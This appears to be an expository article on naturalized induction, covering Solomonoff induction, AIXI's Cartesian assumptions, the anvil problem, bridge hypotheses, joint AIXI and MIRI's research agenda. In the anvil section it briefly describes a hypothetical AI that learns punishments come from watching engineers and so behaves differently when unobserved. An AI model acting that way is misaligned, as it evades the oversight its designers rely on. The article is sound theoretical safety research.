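# Naturalized induction: how an agent can model a world that contains it

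## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the agent outside its world

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an ideal reasoner should learn about a world that contains it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put the problem on its technical agenda in 2014. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) tried to describe mathematically what a solution would look like. "Induction" has its usual philosophical meaning of inferring what one has not observed from what one has. The reasoner is "naturalized" in that it is made of the same stuff as the things it reasons about, and its reasoning is one physical process among others.

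Most of the mathematics of ideal learning assumes that the learner is outside the world its data come from. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, defines perfect prediction under this assumption. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends it to perfect action. No computer can run either, but they are useful as definitions of what a learner would do with unlimited computing power. Researchers working on naturalized induction hope to find an equally exact definition of a learner that is inside its world.

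### Predicting with every program at once

In Solomonoff's setting a source emits bits one at a time, and before each bit a predictor must state the probability that it will be a 1. A Bayesian predictor begins with a list of hypotheses about the source. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a rule that assigns to every finite string $x$ the probability $\nu(x)$ that the output starts with $x$. Each also has a prior weight $w_\nu$ greater than zero, and the weights add up to at most one. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average of the hypotheses:

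$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

Once the predictor has seen $x$, the weight of each hypothesis becomes $w_\nu\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$, its posterior probability. Hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight relative to the rest.

Solomonoff's contribution was to use every program for a universal Turing machine as a hypothesis and to weight each program by its length. A universal Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. This weighting is called the simplicity prior. Soares motivates it by pointing out that there are $2^N$ possible explanations of $N$ bits, so each long one can get only a small share of the total weight. No program has weight zero, so the predictor discards a hypothesis only when the data contradict it.

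Suppose, for example, that a two-bit program prints only ones, a three-bit program prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another three-bit program produces tosses of a fair coin. "All ones" then has weight 1/4, while "alternating, starting with 1" and "fair coin" have weight 1/8 each. (The remaining half of the prior belongs to other programs, which this example leaves out.) The first two bits are 1 and 1. "All ones" assigns this start probability 1, "alternating" assigns it 0, and "fair coin" assigns it 1/4. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding weight yields 1/4, 0 and 1/32, which add up to 9/32. Dividing by that total gives posteriors of 8/9, 0 and 1/9. The next bit is certain to be 1 under "all ones" and has an even chance of being 1 under "fair coin", so the mixture gives 1 the probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18.

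A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes every weight by at most a constant factor, because each machine can run a translator for the other, but the factor can be large. Philosophers still disagree about how far the prior can be called universal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a "Bayesian establishment view" on which any justification of inductive inference is conditional and no prior is universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends Solomonoff induction relative to a vantage point, meaning a universal computer together with whatever information it can already consult. From that vantage point, another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that it had information about the data built in. The problem with reasoners inside their worlds arises for every choice of machine,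 so it does not depend on this dispute.

### Dominance and convergence

The mixture is a sum in which no term is negative, so it can never fall below any one of its terms. For every hypothesis $\mu$ on the list and every string $x$,

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;w_\mu\,\mu(x).$$

A predictor dominates a hypothesis if it gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, with the same fraction for histories of every length. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes this inequality as trivial to prove but central to the proof that Solomonoff's predictor learns.

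The argument is shortest for a source that always emits the same fixed sequence. At each step the predictor gives some probability $q$ to the bit that comes next, so it falls short of certainty by $1-q$, which is never larger than $-\ln q$. The sum of $-\ln q$ over all steps is minus the logarithm of the product of the $q$'s, and that product is at least the probability $\xi$ of the whole string. By dominance, $\xi$ of the string is at least the weight $w$ of the true hypothesis. The total shortfall therefore never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$, however long the sequence runs, so the shortfall at each step must tend to zero. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives this derivation in two lines. For a source with a program of $\ell$ bits, the bound is about $0.69\,\ell$, so the predictor learns simple sources quickly.

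We can check this on the three hypotheses above. Their weights, rescaled to add up to one, are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the ceiling for "all ones" is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the source emits only ones, the shortfalls are 1/8, 5/14, 1/18, 1/34, 1/66 and so on, which add up to about 0.60. The second prediction is worse than the first because "alternating" correctly predicts a 1 in first place but wrongly predicts a 0 in second. After that, only "all ones" and the coin remain, and the coin's weight relative to "all ones" halves with every further 1.

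The proof for random sources is longer, but it also relies on dominance. The probability that the true hypothesis assigns to the data is never more than $1/w$ times the probability that the mixture assigns. If the mixture kept giving wrong probabilities, that ratio would grow without limit. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor converges to the true probabilities for any computable source. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger theorem from Blackwell and Dubins, which covers predictions of the entire future and not just of the next bit. Neither result requires the source to behave the same way over time. If someone who knew the source would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ plus a term of the order of $\sqrt{E}$. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites this bound when it describes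 Solomonoff's convergence as extremely fast.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Solomonoff's prior, in its most common form, is the probability $M(x)$ that a universal machine, fed coin tosses as its program, prints something that starts with $x$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that $M$ agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture in which each hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$.

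Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. If a program stops printing after $x$, its share of $M(x)$ goes to neither "$x$ followed by 0" nor "$x$ followed by 1", so the probabilities of the two continuations can add up to less than $M(x)$. The gap is the probability that the sequence stops after $x$. A function with such gaps is called a semimeasure.

Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. It runs all programs in parallel and, each time one of them finishes printing $x$, adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. We never learn how much is still to be added, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print $x$. A quantity that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. Limit computability is a weaker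 property. The program's successive guesses still converge to the right value, but they may go down as well as up, and there is no known point at which they become accurate. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any time for a preliminary answer. The probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the next bit is only limit computable, because it is a ratio of two rising totals and can therefore move either way.

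*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses dominance to prove that $M$ is not computable. Suppose a program computed $M$. Another program, the source, could run it before each bit and output 0 if $M$ gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. $M$ would then give each bit that came a probability of at most 1/2, and the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. As $t$ grows, this bound falls below the source's fixed weight, but dominance requires $M$'s probability for the source's output to stay at or above that weight. So no program can compute $M$. A similar construction, in which a world runs a copy of the learner and thwarts it, comes up again with AIXI.

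### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI does not only watch. In each turn $t$ it performs an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final turn $m$. Its rule for choosing the next action, written out in full, is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl(r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

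The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $p$ is a program that might be the world. The universal machine $U$ runs $p$ on the actions $a_{1:m}$ and prints percepts, without reading any action before its turn. The innermost sum adds up the simplicity weights of the programs that reproduce every percept received so far and then print one particular future. That total serves as the probability of that future, given the actions. Strictly, one should divide it by the probability of the past, but this is the same for all the options and does not affect the choice. The bracket holds the reward that the future would bring.

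AIXI uses the remaining operators to plan. It averages over percepts because the world determines them, and maximizes over actions because it chooses them itself. These operations alternate in the order the percepts and actions will occur, so a later action can depend on an earlier percept. For example, AIXI might have two buttons and two turns remaining. A program of weight 1/4 gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses left, and a program of weight 1/8 gives a reward of 1 whenever it presses right. Whichever button the agent presses first, it learns from the reward which program is running and can then press the rewarded button. Starting with left has a value of 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 1 = 5/8 and starting with right has a value of 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 = 1/2, so AIXI presses left first.

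*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. In a given environment, another agent may well do better. AIXI may also fail to catch up because it explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior, a shortcoming that Leike and Hutter mention in their paper on Solomonoff induction.

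### Two assumptions

The formula assumes that the agent is outside the program $p$. Actions enter $p$ as input, percepts come out, and there is no other contact. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the game can rewrite the player, and similarly no program in AIXI's sum can alter the maximizing and averaging to its left. Arguments that AIXI misjudges its own hardware start from this separation.

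An agent modelled like this, as separate from its world and connected to it only through fixed input and output channels, is called a Cartesian agent, or "decoupled" by Meulemans and colleagues. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world that it models and acts on. Every robot and person is embedded, but the Cartesian model of them is adequate for many purposes, just as one can analyse a chess player without mentioning the player's body.

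AIXI's other assumption is that the true environment is one of its hypotheses and has positive weight. This is called realizability, or a "grain of truth" in game theory. The convergence theorems depend on it because dominance applies only to hypotheses on the list. The three-hypothesis predictor shows what can happen without it. If the source repeats 1, 1, 0 forever, the first three bits refute both "all ones" and "alternating", leaving only the coin. The predictor then gives every later bit an even chance, although the pattern is obvious. It applies Bayes' rule correctly, but none of its hypotheses describes the pattern.

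AIXI's list is far longer. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and Leike and Hutter call the assumption that the true environment is on the list "rather weak". This seems fair for an agent that stands outside its world, provided that the world is computable. But the list includes no environment that contains AIXI itself.

### The world that AIXI cannot consider

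Predicting is easier for AIXI than choosing. To predict, AIXI averages its hypotheses, and an average of quantities that can be approximated from below can also be approximated from below. The universal mixture therefore belongs to its own hypothesis class. To choose, AIXI must compare the values of its actions. Suppose its approximations so far give pressing left a value of 0.40 and pressing right a value of 0.39. Either figure may still change, and if the true values are exactly equal, no finite amount of computing can establish that.

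Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Their proof again has the world run a copy of the agent. Suppose AIXI's policy is computable. Then there is a computable environment that works out what AIXI would do in each turn, gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly that, and gives a reward of 1 in every turn after the agent first does something else. Because this environment is computable, it is among AIXI's hypotheses, with some weight $w$. When AIXI acts in it, AIXI follows its own policy and so never receives any reward. As it learns to predict the results of its actions, the reward it expects falls towards zero and eventually below $w$. But the hypothesis that describes this environment still has weight at least $w$, and it predicts full reward from then on after a single departure from the policy. Departing is therefore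 worth at least $w$, which is more than AIXI expects from following its policy. This contradicts the definition of AIXI as an agent that always follows the plan with the highest expected reward.

It takes one more step to see that AIXI is beyond the reach of its own hypotheses. Picture a world with a second AIXI in it, where the first agent's actions supply the second's percepts and the first agent sees the second's moves. Suppose that this world were on the list. A program could then approximate the probability of each possible move from below. The move that the second AIXI really makes has probability 1, so its approximation must at some point pass 1/2, and no other move's approximation ever can. Waiting for that moment would be a way of computing AIXI's policy, and there is no such way. The world is not on the list. Its absence violates realizability, and, as Meulemans and colleagues point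 out, AIXI's predictions there need not converge to the truth. (They might converge all the same. The theorem just gives no reason to expect it.)

Accepting a nearly optimal plan narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI in its original infinite-horizon form is not even limit computable, at least for some universal machines. A version that only has to come within a small margin of the best plan is limit computable, if one slightly changes how it values futures that might end. But that still puts it a step above the environments on the list. According to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

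Soares gives a finite version of the problem, so it cannot be dismissed on the grounds that no physical world will ever contain an uncomputable agent. This version uses a predictor that considers only programs shorter than some length $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. Any computer can run it, given enough time. But the predictor has to run a great many such programs every turn, so it takes more than $t$ steps itself, and so does any world that contains it and carries out its computations. The predictor therefore does not consider any such world, and assigns, in Soares's words, "zero probability to its own existence". Raising $t$ does not help, because the predictor then takes longer too.

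Naturalized induction is the problem of how an ideal reasoner should learn about a world that contains and computes it. A solution would have to specify the hypotheses, their weights and what counts as success as exactly as Solomonoff induction does, but for a reasoner too small to simulate the world it is trying to predict.

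## How AIXI fails when it is part of the world it predicts

AIXI's hypotheses leave out every world that contains AIXI, but this alone does not show that the omission is harmful. People also lack complete models of their own brains, and most manage without them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought the omission harmful enough to disqualify AIXI even as an ideal for engineers to approximate. Rob Bensinger presented this view, along with arguments of his own, in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014. The fullest version is his dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), in which he debates Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

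More than ten years later, Wyeth could still find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, so Wyeth and Hutter studied the question. Their results are more mixed than the earlier argument suggests.

### The anvil

A robot that runs AIXI, or a good approximation of it, on a computer inside its head could destroy that computer by dropping a nearby anvil on its head. Bensinger claims that nothing in AIXI's formula counts this as a loss.

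The programs in AIXI's formula supply the percepts and have no influence on the maximizing operators that choose its actions. Under all of AIXI's hypotheses, therefore, it will keep an accurate record of its history and choose the best available action at every turn until the last. A real robot needs working hardware to do either. AIXI has no hypothesis in which the anvil interferes with its reasoning, so it ignores that interference when it decides what to do with the anvil.

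The argument shows that AIXI overlooks the main reason not to drop the anvil, not that it will drop it. Still, a trivial gain might be enough to make it do so. Its expectations about what would happen afterwards depend on its experience. Bensinger suggests that a robot whose camera lens sometimes gets dirty might expect a clearer view once the camera is gone. A robot that has learned how clumsy its body is might expect to lift heavier things without that body.

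Xia proposes several repairs. A scanner could read the states of the computer's transistors and feed them to AIXI as percepts, so that AIXI would learn how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that AIXI would then predict the scanner's output well, but would still plan as if all its future choices came from the formula. Engineers could also punish the robot a little each time it began to lift the anvil. But this protects it only from dangers the engineers foresee, and AIXI may notice that the punishments come from people pressing a button. It would then have reason to try the anvil again when nobody was watching.

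Bensinger cites the fact that people do not drop anvils on their own heads as evidence that a better design is possible. One reader replied that only precautions and constant supervision had kept their children from that kind of mistake. Pain also protects people, and those born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. People may therefore owe their safety to instincts and parents as much as to a better way of forming hypotheses, which weakens Bensinger's evidence.

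### A program with a body in it

Several readers thought that Bensinger had underrated AIXI's hypotheses. One of these hypotheses is a program that simulates a whole physical world, including a robot with a camera and an anvil above it. When the simulated anvil lands, the camera sends a blank signal, the motors stop responding to actions, and the reward stays at zero. AIXI will leave the anvil alone if it gives this program enough weight. The program does not contain AIXI's reasoning, but it correctly predicts that AIXI will receive no more reward.

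Xia suggests adding a special symbol for death to the percepts, or adding programs that halt. Bensinger objects that a program that prints the robot's percepts so far and then "death" forever will always be longer than some program that prints the same percepts and then more of the same, so the death program will get less weight. He compares AIXI to someone who has had a series of strange accidents while making toast and must now decide how likely the universe is to end at the next attempt.

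This argument is convincing for a program that includes death as an extra rule, but a program that simulates physics needs no such rule. To predict the robot's percepts at all well, it must already correctly predict what anvils do to cups and to other cameras, and it would need an extra rule to exempt the robot's own camera. Bensinger's conclusion holds only if the simplest adequate program does not simulate the robot's hardware. Neither he nor his critics worked out which kind of program is shorter, and the answer presumably depends on what the robot has seen.

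Nor does AIXI need new programs to represent an ending, because Solomonoff's mixture already gives some probability to the sequence's stopping. If AIXI counts an ending as zero reward from then on, and all other rewards are positive, then an ending is the worst thing that can happen to it. (If all other rewards are negative, it is the best thing, and AIXI has a reason to seek it.)

The probability AIXI gives to its sequence ending depends on which actions it has tried. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight. Under one, every turn carries a 10% risk of ending the sequence, and under the other there is no risk. After 50 turns, the risky hypothesis has only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, times the weight of the safe one. AIXI becomes more confident that it will survive whatever the true risk is, because it can't learn from the turn that kills it. But a hypothesis under which the sequence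 ends only if the anvil falls makes the same predictions as the safe hypothesis until that happens, so it loses no weight to it before then. AIXI can therefore come to expect that it will go on living and still expect that the anvil would kill it.

Another reader suggested that AIXI could gather evidence about its own destruction if it ran on several machines in different cities that shared their data. Whenever one machine broke, the view from that city would go blank and the motors there would stop responding. AIXI could learn this pattern and predict what would happen if every machine broke. A second reader doubted that AIXI would care, and correctly noted that a blank view is not in itself a loss of reward. But if AIXI earned less reward with fewer machines, it could learn this from the same breakdowns.

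The objection answers much of the anvil problem but is weaker against other kinds of interference. AIXI cannot plan for a blow that will alter its memory, because its formula carries the same record of the past into every later turn. It also cannot assign any value to a faster processor, because the maximizing operators in the formula already choose perfectly in every future it considers.

AIXI also has trouble when others react to its code. In one game set in Botworld, a grid world for studying agents that modify themselves, a robot with a valuable item will come to AIXI's home square only if it inspects AIXI and finds the smallest program that never acts. AIXI can imitate that program by doing nothing, but the robot will still find AIXI's code. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* considers wiring the output channel of AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, to its own source code, but rejects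 this because the result would no longer be AIXItl. A reader replied that it would still be AIXItl for one turn, and would then probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification. The reader thought any agent without detailed knowledge of its environment would have the same trouble.

### Bridge hypotheses

AIXI relates its experience to the world by assuming that its percepts are whatever the true program prints. Bensinger calls this assumption a bridge axiom because no evidence can lead AIXI to revise it. He wanted to replace it with bridge hypotheses, which are rules linking states of a physical model to the agent's observations. The agent would weigh these rules against each other as it weighs theories of physics. A complete hypothesis would have two parts, one describing a world that runs by its own laws and the other identifying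 the agent's experience with something in that world.

Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, explains the idea with Cai, an imaginary program that lives in a grid of black, white and grey tiles and experiences them as colours. One bridge hypothesis links black tiles next to Cai to an experience of cyan, white tiles to yellow and grey tiles to magenta. The same experiences may also fit a world with simpler laws and a more complicated bridge. Suppose one hypothesis takes 30 bits for the laws and 5 for the bridge, while another takes 10 for the laws and 40 for the bridge. If the prior depends on total length, the first has $2^{15}$ (about 33,000) times the weight of the second.

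Bensinger thought an inductor needs such rules for several reasons. With a bridge hypothesis, Cai can consider that its tiles might change so much that no experience corresponds to them any more, or that some modification might make it experience its surroundings as smells. It can also learn from others, just as someone who has never taken a hallucinogen can study what it does to other brains and, assuming the same bridge holds for everyone, predict roughly what it would be like. AIXI cannot treat another agent as the same kind of thing as itself. Bensinger also thought that bridge hypotheses would let an agent apply the simplicity prior to the right object. AIXI looks for the simplest program that would print its percepts, whereas his agent would look for the simplest lawful universe in which something like itself would have those percepts.

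It is not obvious how much of this is new. A program on AIXI's list that simulates physics must also specify which simulated wires carry the percepts, which is already a kind of bridge. One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* described an AIXI that finds a magnifying glass and works out that it turns the image upside down. This AIXI has learned a rule relating the world to what it sees but is still Cartesian. The reader asked which part of a bridge hypothesis identifies one end of the bridge as a "self". Part of the answer may lie in the actions. AIXI's programs can derive percepts from the simulated physics, but they always take actions from outside it. A naturalized agent would need to locate its decisions in the physics as well, and Bensinger did not say how it would then choose between them.

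He admitted that the proposal was informal, and he had doubts about it. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* he worries that a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses is artificial, and that designers might give one kind the wrong complexity penalty relative to the other. In the Cai example, if each bit of the bridge counted half as much as a bit of the laws, the totals would be 32.5 and 30, and the second hypothesis would be favored. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later theory, replaces hand-written bridge rules with an operation called the bridge transform.

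A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, another post in the series, thought updateless decision theory had already solved the problem Bensinger was describing. That theory treats a decision as a logical fact about what a certain algorithm outputs, and logical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for positive whole numbers with $a^n+b^n=c^n$ and $n>2$ will ever find any. An agent could similarly infer what its decision implies about the physical objects that compute it. Yudkowsky replied that this might be one aspect of a bridge but was not a full solution. The version of the theory he knew chose the best mapping from sensory inputs to actions, so it took for granted which inputs were the agent's senses.

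### When something overrides AIXI's actions

Fox's *Anvil Problem* mentions Wyeth's argument that one can patch the problem in practice by redefining what AIXI does after a history it would not have produced. AIXI's definition determines its behaviour as long as it has always followed its own policy, but does not settle what it should do if, for example, an electrode on one of its chips has made its arm move the wrong way.

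The natural extension is to take the recorded actions as given and plan the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The friend's bad moves reveal nothing about the rules of the game, and this version of AIXI likewise learns nothing about its own hardware from the electrode.

Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. It goes through the percepts turn by turn, works out which action AIXI would have chosen, and plans as if AIXI had performed those actions. Suppose AIXI chose to move its arm left, the electrode sent the arm right, and the camera showed it on the right. On the natural extension, AIXI's history contains a move to the right followed by a view of the arm on the right, which needs no explanation. On Wyeth's version, the same view follows a move to the left, so hypotheses that current in that chip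 changes what the arm does will gain weight.

Wyeth proves that this version deals properly with such interference. Under any rule for overriding the agent's actions, the modified AIXI receives each sequence of percepts with exactly the same probability as an ordinary AIXI in an environment that applies the rule to the actions it receives. If the rule is computable and the original environment was on AIXI's list, the new environment is on the list too, and AIXI deals with it as well as it deals with anything.

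The argument from this theorem to the anvil is partly informal. Engineers would first have to interfere with the robot's hardware in harmless ways while the robot watched. The simplest account of what it saw would include some physics of its chips, and this physics would imply that a crushed chip permanently overrides its actions. AIXI would then learn that damaged hardware can stop its choices from affecting the world, but it would still not believe that the choices themselves depend on its hardware. Wyeth expects AIXI to give less weight to the rival hypothesis that the chips alone move the arm and its choices have no effect. That hypothesis would have to predict AIXI's choices from physics, which is very hard, while the simplest account takes them as given.

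The argument also assumes that some machine already computes AIXI's policy almost perfectly. A real machine would make mistakes, though fewer with more computing power. It might regard its past mistakes as overridden actions and conclude that more computing power would prevent them, which would give it a reason to upgrade. Wyeth could not prove that this would happen. Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, since people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine.

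### Joint AIXI

A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Others had generally assumed that it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$ are distributions over whole histories of alternating actions and percepts, and the same rules may generate both. The prior over these hypotheses is Solomonoff's universal distribution, which here treats an action as another symbol in the sequence.

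To predict the next percept after a history $h$ and an action $a$, joint AIXI averages its hypotheses with the weights

$$w_i(h a)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h a)}$$

Because the action $a$ appears in the numerator, a hypothesis that gave the action a high probability gains weight before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, actions are inputs that no hypothesis predicts, so only percepts can change the weights.

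For example, suppose joint AIXI has two hypotheses of equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9 and then receives a reward of 1 whichever button it pressed. Under the second, it presses left with probability 0.1 and receives nothing either way. When joint AIXI considers pressing left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.9. When it considers pressing right, it expects 0.1. It therefore presses left, even though the choice of button doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis. An ordinary AIXI that gave equal weight to "always a reward" and "never a reward" would expect 0.5 from either button.

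This is how evidential decision theory works. It judges an action by what the action would be evidence for, whereas causal decision theory judges it by what it would cause. The difference comes entirely from hypotheses that link the agent's behaviour to its environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that if policy and environment are independent, so that the weight of each pair is the product of two separate weights, the result is AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. They also describe a hybrid that takes its environments from the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts. The hybrid dominates AIXI's mixture, and therefore every environment on AIXI's list.

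Joint AIXI does have hypotheses on which a smashed computer produces gibberish as its actions. However, it plans in the same way as AIXI. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward and assumes that it will carry out that policy to the end, even in futures where its hypotheses predict gibberish. Wyeth and Hutter ask whether Joint AIXI learns to predict its environment at all, and do not say whether it would drop the anvil.

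### Learning that one bit copies another

Solomonoff's theorem does not answer this question, because it applies only when the whole sequence comes from a source among the hypotheses, and joint AIXI's sequence includes its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume that these actions, like AIXI's, come from a process too hard to compute to be among the hypotheses. Since nothing useful is known about such actions in general, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions and joint AIXI only has to predict the percepts.

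Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already studied a problem of the same form in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They considered a sequence in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits. In a practical case, a program learning to read handwriting receives an image, then the letter it shows, then another image. The letters depend on the images in a fairly simple way, even if no simple process generates the images. Hutter had asked in 2004 whether Solomonoff induction can learn such partial patterns, and the question stayed open for six years.

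The universal distribution $M$ sometimes fails to learn that each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. For some choices of the odd bits, the probability that $M$ gives to the correct even bit never settles at 1. Such sequences are rare. If a program generates the odd bits, the whole sequence is computable and $M$ learns it. If a fair coin generates them, $M$ learns the pattern with probability 1, because "toss a coin, then repeat the result" is one of its hypotheses. The sequences on which $M$ fails have total probability 0 under coin tossing, so it takes an adversary to find them.

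Wyeth and Hutter treat the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. In their environment, the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, there are infinitely many steps at which joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards is the product of its probabilities for each reward in turn, so it tends to zero. AIXI's own mixture dominates this environment, which gives the correct rewards probability 1, so AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI's distribution therefore does not dominate AIXI's, and it lacks the guarantee behind AIXI's learning. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's distribution does not dominate joint AIXI's either.

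Normalizing the distribution repairs the failure. Normalization divides the probabilities that $M$ gives to the two possible next bits by their sum, so that they add up to 1 and leave no probability for the sequence stopping. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized distribution learns partial patterns. Their result applies to any program that reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or declines to. If the program always finishes its calculation, is never wrong about the sequence in question, and makes infinitely many predictions, then the normalized probability of the bits it predicts tends to 1.

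The proof compares two ways of producing a string. While $M(x)$ counts every program whose output starts with $x$, another quantity, $m(x)$, is the total weight of the programs that print exactly $x$ and then stop. (These programs also have to mark their own end, so that none of them is the beginning of another.) Suppose that $x$ is the sequence so far together with the correct next bit, and $x'$ is the same with the last bit wrong. A program that prints $x'$ contradicts the predictor at that point. Because the predictor always finishes, one can detect the contradiction and cut the output off there, which turns the program into one that prints exactly $x'$ and stops. So $M(x')$ is at most a constant times $m(x')$. Flipping the last bit of a string takes only a short addition to a program, so $m(x')$ is in turn at most a constant times $m(x)$. Together these give

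$$\frac{M(x')}{M(x)}\;\le\;c\,\frac{m(x)}{M(x)}$$

for some constant $c$. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the ratio on the right tends to zero along every infinite sequence. The wrong bit's share of the normalized probability therefore tends to zero too.

This also explains what goes wrong without normalization. Normalizing never lowers the probability of the wrong bit, so that probability must tend to zero under $M$ as well. Nearly all the probability that $M$ doesn't give to the correct bit must therefore eventually go to the sequence ending. For example, $M$ might give 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong bit and 0.399 to an ending. After normalization the correct bit has 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. In the copying environment, then, joint AIXI keeps expecting its history to end before any reward comes, rather than expecting the wrong reward. Bensinger feared that AIXI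 would never take its own end seriously, but joint AIXI can make the opposite mistake.

Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to every deterministic environment on AIXI's list. In such an environment, a program can compute each percept from the history by waiting until that percept's approximated probability passes 1/2. Normalized joint AIXI therefore learns to predict the percepts whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the percepts never stop. They doubt that this extends to stochastic environments but have not shown that it doesn't. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the learning takes, whereas Solomonoff's bound for a deterministic source depends only on the weight of the true hypothesis.

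Nobody has shown that joint AIXI ever runs into this problem through its own choices. The negative result depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and the actions joint AIXI picks for itself may never form one of the bad sequences. There is some reason for optimism in the copying environment, where an agent only has to keep pressing 1 to get reward. If joint AIXI did so from some turn onwards, its history would be computable and it would learn the environment. It could fail only if its actions never settled into a computable pattern. But this reasoning applies only to one very simple environment, and Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments generally. They think reflective AIXI resolves the difficulty, because its hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, and so include the process that produces its own actions.

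## What MIRI said a solution must supply

Wyeth and Hutter could test joint AIXI exactly, by checking whether its predictions approach the truth. In 2014 nobody had a comparable test for an agent that is fully part of its world. MIRI's researchers thought they should define one before trying to design such an agent.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe six research topics that they expected to make advanced AI safer. One is "realistic world-models", the study of agents that learn and pursue goals inside a physical world. Its two technical problems are naturalized induction and ontology identification, which means finding in a model of the world the things a goal refers to. The other topics are decision theory, reasoning about computations one has not run, reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, tolerating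 designers' mistakes, and specifying goals.

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of chess to argue for starting with definitions. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, could not be a machine, because no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. There was in fact a man hidden inside. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but without this idea it is hard to say what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence. They concede that practice often comes before theory, but argue that some theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

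### Environments, scores and distributions

In his January 2015 report, Soares uses Solomonoff's and Hutter's work as models of how to state such a problem. He separates the problem each of them posed from its solution, and divides each problem into three parts: a set of possible environments, a score for how well an agent does in one environment, and a distribution that weights the environments.

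In Solomonoff's problem, the environments are all the Turing machines that write one bit after another without going back. Let $M_t$ be the bit that machine $M$ writes in turn $t$, and let $A_t$ be the probability that agent $A$ gave to its being a 1. The score is

$$S_M(A)=\sum_t \bigl[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\bigr].$$

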